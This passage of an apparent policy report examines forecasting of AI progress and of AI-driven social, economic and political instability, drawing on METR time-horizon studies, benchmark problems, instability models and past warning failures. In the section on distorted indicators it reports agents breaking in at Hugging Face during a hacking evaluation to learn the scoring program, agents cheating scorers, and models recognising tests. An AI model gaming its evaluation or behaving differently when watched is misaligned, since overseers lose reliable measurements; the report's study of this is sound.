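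Frequent publication requires frequent measurement, which is hard even for specialists. One METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every important model. In the summer of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no estimate. METR released longer tasks more than six months after its notice about the 16-hour limit. At a four-month doubling rate, time horizons could triple in that period.

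### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, sometimes within a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. The best model that month managed a little over two hours. For 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's best estimate for Anthropic, published in November, was that progress had become about twice as fast.

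Another forecast soon proved too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made in early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Its median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. A month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. By November the reported figure was about a working week, or close to 40 hours.

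How accurate a forecast seems can also depend on when someone checks it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems that automate their own development within a few years. In August 2025, commenters replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, judged that it predicted faster progress than was occurring. It predicted a score of 85 per cent on a programming test by the end of that month, and the best model had scored 75. One commenter read its chart as predicting an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 and thought this was out of reach, since GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of four hours in early 2026, so that part of the forecast was only a few months late.

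Scores on a test are especially hard to forecast when they start near zero, because there is no trend to extend. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 63 per cent in September, both using the foundation's standard set-up. A forecaster who saw only the March result could reasonably have expected either a long plateau or a sudden rise.

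The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of experts on AI progress. In 2026, it concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates that progress. In its June 2026 report, the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The report uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can score that forecast for decades, so the panel's shorter-range predictions are a better test of its judgement.

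Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, had fallen from 50 years away to about five by 2025, which implies a date of roughly 2030. In July 2026, the site's median for the first general AI system was October 2032. Forecasters had apparently pushed the date back even as AI systems passed harder tests.

AI forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the median from the year before. Different wordings of the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. A monitoring body that quotes one of these dates without the exact question gives governments almost no usable information.

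METR's Anthropic study prompted forecasters to revise their forecasts again in November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50% and thought that some people were overreacting. They had largely the same evidence, but small differences in the assumed rate of acceleration produce very different dates.

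Sarma and colleagues regard the lack of resolved forecasts as a central weakness of the field. Until the outcomes of more predictions are known, nobody can tell which forecasters to trust. They propose forecasting milestones on the way to AGI and having outsiders challenge the assumptions of influential forecasting models. An unusual limitation of their review is that language models wrote most of its first draft. The researchers checked the references but say the models may have had shared blind spots.

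### Benchmarks and real work

The most substantial argument that forecasts run too high comes from records of AI use inside companies. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Task lengths estimated from test scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

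If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the forecast capabilities would still arrive, but about 20 months later, because 33 is about five doublings and each takes four months. Naam argues, however, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at these low success rates had more than doubled in seven months. Some of the gain may reflect changes in the work that researchers chose to delegate.

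Both findings can be true if AI agents are completing longer tasks but remain unreliable on many short ones. Success rates also vary by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The benchmark trend is then a better guide to what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts than to how soon a company could leave an agent unsupervised.

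### What distorts the indicators

**Saturation.** Leading tests often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran Astra on 37 tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Once a model passes nearly everything, there is little left for the fitted curve to measure. In December 2026 OpenAI suggested tracking perplexity instead, thezvi reported in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it has no pass mark, but it is only loosely connected to any particular danger.

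If test questions appear in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair problems, had this fault. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores. The benchmark also had faulty checks that lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. These affected at least 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

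An agent may cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a hacking evaluation, and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked. METR has people check suspicious runs and correct the scores, which makes results more trustworthy but slower to produce.

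**Evaluation awareness.** The UN panel's warning that some models can detect testing has experimental support. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that models can recognise tests, though they may not change their behaviour when they do. The models studied are now old, and newer ones may do better.

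Outside forecasters usually see only the models that companies release. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and saw scores for three internal models that were better than those of any public model, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* thezvi argues that these internal models made it hard to maintain that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its earlier pace, as one could argue from public models alone. METR estimated that progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

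The cause of this acceleration is less certain. METR attributes about 80 per cent of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The cause matters for forecasting because spending will eventually reach a limit, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep the acceleration going.

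### Capability thresholds as warnings

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which someone has agreed to take further precautions, such as tighter security. Forecasting when a model will reach the threshold therefore helps show when those precautions will be needed. The EU AI Act's threshold is based on computing power, so a developer can predict when a model will cross it. Thresholds based on what a model can do track the danger more closely, but testers can't confirm that a model has crossed one until the model exists.

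Developers set most of the capability thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has reached them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking ability on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, "Critical", according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical", and it began releasing Astra on 3 September, so outsiders had less than four weeks' notice.

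Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when AI lets the company make two years' worth of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's estimate for October was almost exactly at the threshold, but its range, a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, was too wide to show whether the company had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it probably had. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

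The useful margin between an alarm and a danger depends on the rate of progress:

margin = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / alarm level).

If abilities double every four months, they grow about 2.6-fold during the 165-day response in the earlier hospital example, so the alarm must go off at or below 39 per cent of the dangerous level. If models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, the alarm should be set below 16 hours, where METR's measurements were becoming unreliable in the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, estimated with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, could have been well below the alarm level or already above the dangerous level.

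Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend combining several imperfect indicators and deciding beforehand which results would force a government to revise its plans. One trigger they suggest is an AI system that can complete several-week software projects without help. If the reports of a one-week horizon in November 2026 are right, and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI would complete two-week tasks about half the time by March 2027.

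## Predicting social, economic and political instability

Even if AI systems can complete two-week software projects by spring 2027, a labour ministry will still not know how many programmers will lose their jobs or whether anyone will protest about it. Both outcomes depend on what companies, customers and governments do with the systems.

### From capability to outcome

The United Nations panel's July report separates five stages: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. If an AI agent could settle insurance claims as well as a junior clerk can, much could still change from one stage to the next.

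The technology itself is uncertain, because an agent that passes a test with tidy documents may fail when half of them are missing. Access depends on price, cloud services and language, so an insurer in Nairobi may have no version that works well in Swahili. Adoption takes even longer because the insurer has to digitise its files, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible when the agent wrongly refuses a claim. The panel also lists doubtful returns and resistance to change as obstacles, though new companies built around AI can avoid some of them. Diffusion varies between firms, industries and countries. Insurers with cheaper claims handling may dismiss clerks, stop replacing those who leave, or sell more policies and keep everyone.

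The panel's chain stops at economic outcomes, but instability also depends on how people react to them. Clerks who lose their jobs may retrain, vote for a new party or riot. The panel notes that the occupations most exposed to AI are unusually skilled and well paid, which may "invert the politics of automation". Lawyers and accountants have more money and better political contacts than factory workers had, so they may win protection early. That could prevent unrest or push the losses onto people with less influence.

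Uncertainty builds up quickly along such a chain. Four links connect the five stages, and a fifth connects economic outcomes to unrest. A monitor who is 80 per cent sure of each link, given the one before, can be only 33 per cent sure of the whole path (0.8⁵).

Timing also makes prediction difficult. Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for a period in which firms spend heavily on reorganising their work before output rises. During that period, weak effects on the economy may be followed by a large shock or by none.

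Even if everyone agreed on how fast AI will improve, most of the dispute about its economic effects would remain, according to a survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters that the panel cites. Their median forecast for growth in US total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) was 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 per cent if AI advances rapidly. Most of their disagreement remained when they considered the same scenario of AI progress, and little of it came from differences between scenarios.

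### The record of instability models

Political scientists have tried to predict unrest more directly, from the characteristics of countries. The best-known attempt came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of democratic or central government.

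They borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. For each of the 117 episodes with usable data, they picked three countries in the same region that stayed calm at the time, and compared conditions two years before the crisis. Four variables were enough to tell the groups apart:

- the type of political regime
- infant mortality
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states
- official discrimination against a minority

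The regimes most at risk of a crisis were partial democracies split into blocs that refused to compromise. Their odds of a crisis were more than 30 times those of full autocracies, other things being equal. The model correctly classified about 80 per cent of both the crises and the calm cases. More complicated versions, including neural networks, did not do substantially better.

Recession, inflation and inequality added nothing significant to the model, although AI would most plausibly cause unrest through them. They could still contribute to instability. A recession may topple only governments that were already weak, and the regime variable would then already capture most of the risk.

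Goldstone and colleagues also tested how well an analyst with the model could have predicted crises from 1995 to 2004. Of 21 crises, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years earlier. The test was somewhat generous, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's predictive power had peaked in that same decade and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explained only part of the decline. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, which is discouraging for attempts to add a new cause such as AI to an old model.

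### Why most alarms are false

When an "80 per cent accurate" model predicts rare events, nearly all of its alarms are wrong, although readers might expect four out of five to be right.

Take 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), of which 20 end in a crisis. A model catches 80 per cent of the crises, or 16. It also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 980 calm cases, or 196. It therefore raises 212 alarms, of which 16, or about 7.5 per cent, are right. In general,

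share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate (how often crises happen), s is the share of crises the model catches and f is the share of calm cases it wrongly flags. The real test by Goldstone and colleagues gave almost the same result.

| | Worked example | Goldstone and colleagues, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 1,000 | 1,246 |
| Crises flagged | 16 | 18 |
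| Crises missed | 4 | 3 |
| Calm cases wrongly flagged | 196 | 233 |
| Calm cases correctly passed over | 784 | 992 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 7.5% | 7.2% |

A United States Institute of Peace report on forecasting methods suggested that major advances over expert judgement were possible, and cited models with over 80 per cent accuracy. An official could easily mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged country will fall into crisis, an estimate that would be about 11 times too high.

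Still, a country that the model flagged in the 1995–2004 test was about 24 times as likely to have a crisis as one it did not flag. This makes the flags useful for deciding which embassies need more staff, but a poor basis for evacuating them. To be right in half its alarms while catching the same 16 crises, the model in the worked example could wrongly flag at most 16 calm cases, or 1.6 per cent of all calm cases.

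### Peaceful countries and probable ranges

Base rates are even lower in countries with no recent violence. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) counted an outbreak whenever a month with a death from armed conflict followed a peaceful month. The monthly chance of a new outbreak was close to 40 per cent immediately after a conflict and about 0.2 per cent after ten years of peace. Almost 90 per cent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous conflict, so a model can score well by predicting that violence will return to places that recently had it.

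To improve on that, Mueller and Rauh collected more than four million newspaper articles on over 190 countries, used software to sort the words into 30 topics such as terrorism and trade, and trained a model on how coverage changed before violence. For each month from 2005 to 2020, the model used only earlier data. The scores below give the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an outbreak than to a randomly chosen calm month. Guessing would score 0.50.

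| Information used | All countries | Countries at peace for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| History of conflict | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Newspaper topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In peaceful countries, nearly all the predictive power came from news coverage rather than history. Useful signs included a drop in newspaper coverage of trade and the economy before outbreaks. But outbreaks in these countries are so rare that even with a score of 0.79, most alarms would be false. If a model caught 80 per cent of outbreaks and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of calm months, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right.

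Whether such alarms are worth acting on depends on how well the response works. Section one's rule compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would fully prevent. If it succeeds only some of the time, acting pays when

risk > cost of acting / (chance that acting works × loss).

Mueller and Rauh assumed that an intervention costs $1 billion and a conflict $100 billion. If one intervention in four succeeds, the formula gives a threshold for intervening of 4 per cent. If only one in twenty succeeds, the threshold is 20 per cent. In their simulations, the best thresholds were 4.7 per cent and close to 20 per cent. The costs are guesses, but in general a government whose interventions rarely succeed needs a much better forecast than one whose interventions succeed more often.

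Forecasters can also avoid yes-or-no alarms. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run jointly from Uppsala and Oslo, issues monthly forecasts of armed conflict up to three years ahead, according to Uppsala University's *VIEWS*. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) explains why a single number is a poor forecast. Severe tension can last a long time before anyone is killed, so the best single guess for most countries is no violence. If a country has a 95 per cent chance of no deaths next month and a 5 per cent chance of 2,000, neither the most likely figure (zero) nor the average (100) would help a relief agency.

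The organisers therefore asked research teams for a range of possible death tolls and how likely each was. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes how the teams predicted deaths for every country and month from July 2024 to June 2025, and how the organisers scored the forecasts as the real figures came in. Because the outcomes had not happened yet, nobody could adjust a model to fit them. This makes the challenge better evidence than the project's self-assessment, in which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2026) gave its own validation procedures the highest mark. PRIO reports that Håvard Hegre, who leads the project, recommends using the forecasts to decide where attention and resources are likely to be needed most.

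### Shocks with no past cases

All these models were trained on past crises. A body monitoring AI-driven instability has no comparable set of past cases, and a model can't estimate the effect of a cause that hardly varies in its data.

The absence of past cases sets a loose upper limit on the probability of a crisis. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 3/n. If a monitor has watched 160 countries for four years without seeing a national crisis caused by AI, the limit is 3/640, or just under 0.5 per cent per country each year. That would still allow about three such crises worldwide every four years. The limit also assumes that the countries are independent and that next year's AI resembles last year's. Neither assumption holds, since a single model may be in use in all 160 countries and capabilities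 are doubling within months.

AI shocks may also begin in the countries that instability models rate as safest. Goldstone and colleagues classified every OECD member as a full democracy, and many of the first companies to adopt AI are in rich democracies. These countries mostly resemble the cases that Mueller and Rauh describe as hard to predict, with long periods of calm and little past conflict on which to base a forecast.

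A more realistic aim is to predict which countries would cope badly with a shock, whatever its source. Goldstone and colleagues suggested that their model was actually measuring resilience. A monitor could combine such a measure with local data on AI use to identify countries with both a large workforce exposed to AI and a divided political system. The resulting ranking of vulnerability would not predict when instability would occur, but officials could use it to decide where to prepare first.

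### Young workers as an early signal

The clearest candidate for an early sign of a labour shock comes from American payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University compared young workers in occupations that AI could readily affect, such as software development, with those in less exposed jobs. Although its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", their August 2026 update found that employment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent below that of their peers, wider than the 15 per cent gap in the UN panel's report.

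In 2023 and 2024, Danish researchers Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were common at work, but the estimates ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2 per cent.

The UN panel may be right that different institutions explain why the Danish and American findings differ, but job protection is not an obvious part of that explanation, because Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily. The age of the data may matter more, because the Danish surveys ended before AI agents were widely used, while the American update covers a period when companies could delegate whole tasks to them.

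The two studies also make different comparisons, and each has a weakness. The American researchers compare occupations, so anything else that hurt young programmers could look like an effect of AI. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. The researchers adjust for shocks to a whole firm, but this can't remove a slump in one occupation across many firms. The Danish researchers compare workers and workplaces by their use of chatbots, so they could miss an effect that reached everyone, such as every firm in an industry hiring fewer trainees because it expected AI to improve.

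Monitors could use this evidence to warn that young Americans are finding it harder to enter certain occupations, that AI is a plausible cause, and that the gap has not closed. The evidence doesn't support a forecast of mass unemployment. The affected group is also too small for its losses to show clearly in national statistics. If these workers made up 1 per cent of the workforce, a 19 per cent shortfall would lower total employment by about 0.2 per cent. A ministry that waited for the national unemployment rate to rise would lose most of its time to prepare.

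Layoff announcements arrive quickly, but the United Nations panel cautions against "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate AI's part in their decisions. An executive whose company has lost customers, for example, may prefer to tell investors that AI made the staff unnecessary. Monthly records of hiring by age, occupation and the employer's use of AI would be more reliable. If several countries collected these records in the same way, and a gap opened in Denmark a year or two after the American one, that would suggest the difference between the countries was due to timing rather than institutions.

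Monitoring bodies would need separate data on poorer countries. Most of the evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, while two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. If American companies replaced call-centre workers in Manila with AI, neither the American payroll records nor the Danish registers would show it.

### What financial authorities can see

Bank regulators have an advantage over other monitors because banks must already answer their questions. Three international bodies follow AI in finance: the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies; the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks; and the International Monetary Fund. Their main concerns about financial firms' use of AI are shared models, dependence on a few suppliers, and cyberattacks.

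Sharing a model is dangerous even when the model is good. Suppose ten banks build their own models for judging a new type of loan, and each model has a 5 per cent chance of getting it badly wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If all ten banks buy the same model, the chance is 5 per cent. A regulator who inspects the banks one at a time would see no difference, since each bank's risk is 5 per cent in both cases.

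The banks may not know that they share a model, because they can buy from different software companies that all rely on the same AI developer. According to the UN panel, the three largest providers have over 60 per cent of the market for cloud services and for access to AI models through other companies' software. The largest company in each of the markets for AI chip design, AI chip manufacture and the most advanced chipmaking equipment has 80 per cent or more. An outage at one supplier could therefore stop payments at several banks that appear to have no supplier in common.

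Cyber risk became more urgent in April 2026 with the discoveries by Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel describes a joint effort by AI developers, technology companies and financial institutions to find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them. Banks outside the first group of partners had to wait for the fixes.

The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report on monitoring AI found that most authorities were at an early stage. They relied heavily on surveys, used different definitions of AI and could not easily compare answers across countries. They also found it hard to judge how essential a supplier's service was, or which other companies the supplier relied on. To detect whether ten banks depend on the same model or company, regulators would need a common register showing which model each bank uses for which decisions, and which company ultimately runs it.

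In 2026 they also warned about a different danger, the money invested in AI. In January the IMF listed a reassessment of AI's prospects among the main risks to the world economy. If investors stopped believing in the expected productivity gains, investment could fall and share prices could drop abruptly. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements wrote in the same month that AI companies were shifting from profits to borrowing to pay for data centres, including borrowing from private credit funds. Those funds disclose less than banks do, so regulators know less about who would bear the losses. Both are sound strategic warnings, though the IMF failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis.

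Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board for AI in Foreign Affairs in 2023. The board would bring together national regulators and international standard-setters to identify threats to global stability from AI and contain disruptions before they spread. Bremmer and Suleyman modelled its role on financial bodies that try to limit risks to the whole system without stopping growth.

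Members of an AI board modelled on the Financial Stability Board could act in their own countries on what they learned, whereas a scientific panel can only report. But the Financial Stability Board has little power of its own and depends on national regulators who can demand banks' records and order banks to hold more capital. Few countries have a regulator with comparable powers over AI developers. Without such regulators, members of the new board could share concerns but not much data, and the board would first have to persuade governments to create them.

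### When a warning changes the outcome

People respond to warnings about unrest, jobs and banks, and their responses change what happens. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that their cost calculation is realistic only if the forecast does not affect its own performance.

A warning works best when it leads people to prevent the emergency it predicts. Programmes in 12 countries have used forecasts of food shortages to trigger help before families run out of food. The UN panel reports evidence of better diets and fewer households selling their belongings in distress. Where such help works, the predicted emergency is milder or does not happen, so the forecast proves wrong.

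When governments act on a warning and prevent a crisis, the forecasting model looks less accurate. In the example of 1,000 country-years, suppose governments respond to every alarm and prevent a quarter of the 16 crises that the model caught. The record would then contain 12 correct alarms out of 212, or 5.7 per cent instead of 7.5. If they prevented all 16, it would contain 212 false alarms and four missed crises, and a reviewer would conclude that the model was worthless. Worse, anyone who retrained the model on those years would train it to treat the danger signs as harmless. To avoid this, a monitor has to compare similar cases in which governments did and did not act.

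Warning of a harm can also cause it. A bank that lends out most of its deposits may have enough cash to repay 15 per cent of them at once. If a regulator announces that AI agents could drain the bank within an hour, and depositors withdraw 20 per cent to be safe, the bank fails even though its loans are good. Saying nothing is also risky, because news of the weakness may leak. Regulators can reduce the danger by warning the bank privately first, or by publishing the problem together with the remedy. American authorities did the latter in 2009, when they published bank stress test results and promised public capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately.

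A wrong forecast about jobs would do damage more slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. A decade later, hospitals still needed radiologists. If medical students had followed his advice, there would have been a shortage of them. Young people who hear today that programming has no future also have to decide whether to act on that prediction, several years before they enter the job market.

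The danger between states is a race to develop military AI. In a simple example, two governments would both rather develop it slowly, provided the other does the same. Each values mutual restraint at 4, racing ahead of a slow rival at 3, a race between both at 2, and being slow while the rival races at 0. If p is the chance that the rival races, restraint is worth 4(1 − p) and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is below one third.

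Now a monitoring body warns that a decisive military advantage from AI may be close. Neither government wants a race any more than before, but each raises its estimate of the chance that the other will start one from 20 to 40 per cent, and both start racing. This could happen even if the warning was accurate about the technology. The monitoring body could have made a race less likely by giving both governments the same information at the same time, along with credible evidence of the other's actions.

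## How older warning systems performed

International bodies were warning about banking crises, epidemics, poor harvests and wars long before any of them monitored AI. Investigators have since established who knew what, and when, in several of the worst failures.

### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

The IMF monitors its members' economies and warns them of risks. Its Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of IMF management, reviewed the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators asked whether IMF economists had noticed the growing dangers and told members about them. They did not expect the IMF to have predicted the date or size of the crisis.

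Some economists had noticed the risks. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, warned a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole that new financial products could make countries more vulnerable. He described how a loss of confidence might stop banks lending to each other, which is roughly what happened from 2007. The IMF put his speech on its website but did not change its work programme. Evaluators heard several explanations for this, including that colleagues thought the danger improbable and that other departments resented his taking the lead on finance.

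The IMF's twice-yearly report on financial stability listed many of the relevant risks, but in general terms and without estimating their scale. Its report on the world economy, which shaped most of its public statements, was much more optimistic. In April 2007 it forecast that growth would stay strong, although American house prices had peaked the year before. A year later the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, and senior officials in some rich countries called this alarmist. That summer its managers were again saying that the worst was over, but the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September.

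The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that missing data was not a core reason for the failure. Staff had ignored or misread figures on credit and debt that they already had, and they produced the $1 trillion estimate without new access to data. The office put more blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its shared assumptions. Most IMF economists believed that markets would discipline large banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. The IMF had run a regular check for vulnerable economies since the Asian crisis of the 1990s, but the check left out advanced economies, even though some board members wanted them included.

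IMF staff were reluctant to contradict the largest member countries and felt freer to criticise smaller ones. Several senior employees thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and another said of the biggest shareholders, "you're owned by these governments". Evaluators found no open American pressure to change the IMF's message, though some other large economies did push for softer wording. The evaluators considered self-censorship the only political factor that might have mattered much. But staff might have given the same reassuring advice even if they had felt free to dissent, because most of them agreed with the American and British authorities.

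### A private warning for ministers

During the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board to warn jointly of unlikely but very damaging events. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) says the results of this joint exercise are confidential to allow candid discussion and to avoid confusion with the IMF's main forecast. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) says the exercise is meant to identify weaknesses that could trigger a crisis and ways to reduce them, not to predict crises.

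Twice a year, the two bodies brief about 50 ministers and central bank governors in private. In April 2013 the IMF discussed what might happen if central banks began to withdraw their emergency support for the economy. A month later the US Federal Reserve said it might buy fewer bonds, and investors pulled money out of many developing economies. The IMF's public report on financial stability discussed this danger only afterwards, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Multilateral Surveillance* (2019).

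The IMF's half of the briefing can be more candid than the Financial Stability Board's, perhaps because a temporary team prepares it outside the usual departments, skips the normal internal review and reports to one senior manager. The Board first circulates its half to a committee of its members, who can object. The Board's presentation provokes less discussion, partly because many of the ministers and governors have already seen the material.

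Secrecy limits who can use the warnings from the Early Warning Exercise, which the IMF runs with the Financial Stability Board. Fewer than a third of IMF members attend the briefing, and even in those countries most senior officials never learn what was discussed. Outsiders can't count the false alarms or find out whether any minister acted on the April 2013 warning. A month's notice would also have been too short for most countries to reduce their foreign debts. Momani, Brooks and colleagues (2013) argued that the exercise had not reached its potential, in particular because the two institutions had gained too little from working together.

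### The World Health Organization and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) heard about COVID-19 very quickly. The dates come from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the cases by three separate routes |
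| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets but cannot agree |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

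On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's disease agency emailed WHO after seeing media reports of the outbreak in Wuhan, software that scans public sources picked up a translated news story, and WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin from the Wuhan authorities. After that, WHO needed Beijing's cooperation. It asked China for information on 1 January, agreed with China on 15 January to visit Wuhan, and arrived on 20 January.

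An international emergency is the highest alert WHO can declare. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the committee's disagreement delayed the declaration by eight days. The panel blamed the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such alerts, for requiring slow verification and confidentiality. WHO had said that the virus might spread between people, but the panel thought it could also have advised governments to assume that it did until evidence showed otherwise.

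Governments then lost much more time than the committee had. Most took no forceful action until March, although the committee had said strong measures could still interrupt the spread. The panel called February "a lost month". Many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. Many people were also waiting for WHO to use the word "pandemic", which the Regulations did not define. In 2024 WHO's members added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but governments could still wait and see after it was declared.

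The panel compared 28 countries and found that those that acted early did much better. Several of these, mainly in Asia, had set up clear chains of command after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Other differences affected the results. New Zealand, for example, is a remote island country. But every government received the alarm on the same day, so the alarm itself cannot explain why some acted weeks before others.

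### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

Famine monitors gave far more notice than WHO could. FEWS NET, a US-funded warning network, forecast poor rains in Somalia in August 2010, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) says that the network and a monitoring unit of the UN's food agency issued warnings for 11 months, including one in March 2011 that specifically mentioned famine. The UN declared a famine in July. The crisis probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them under five, according to Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017).

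Most donors waited for the declaration before giving on a large scale. Australian officials in Nairobi and Canberra noticed the deterioration early in 2011 and secured some money, including $3 million in March, according to DFAT's *The Australian response*, a government evaluation. But Australia, too, did not respond on a large scale until July.

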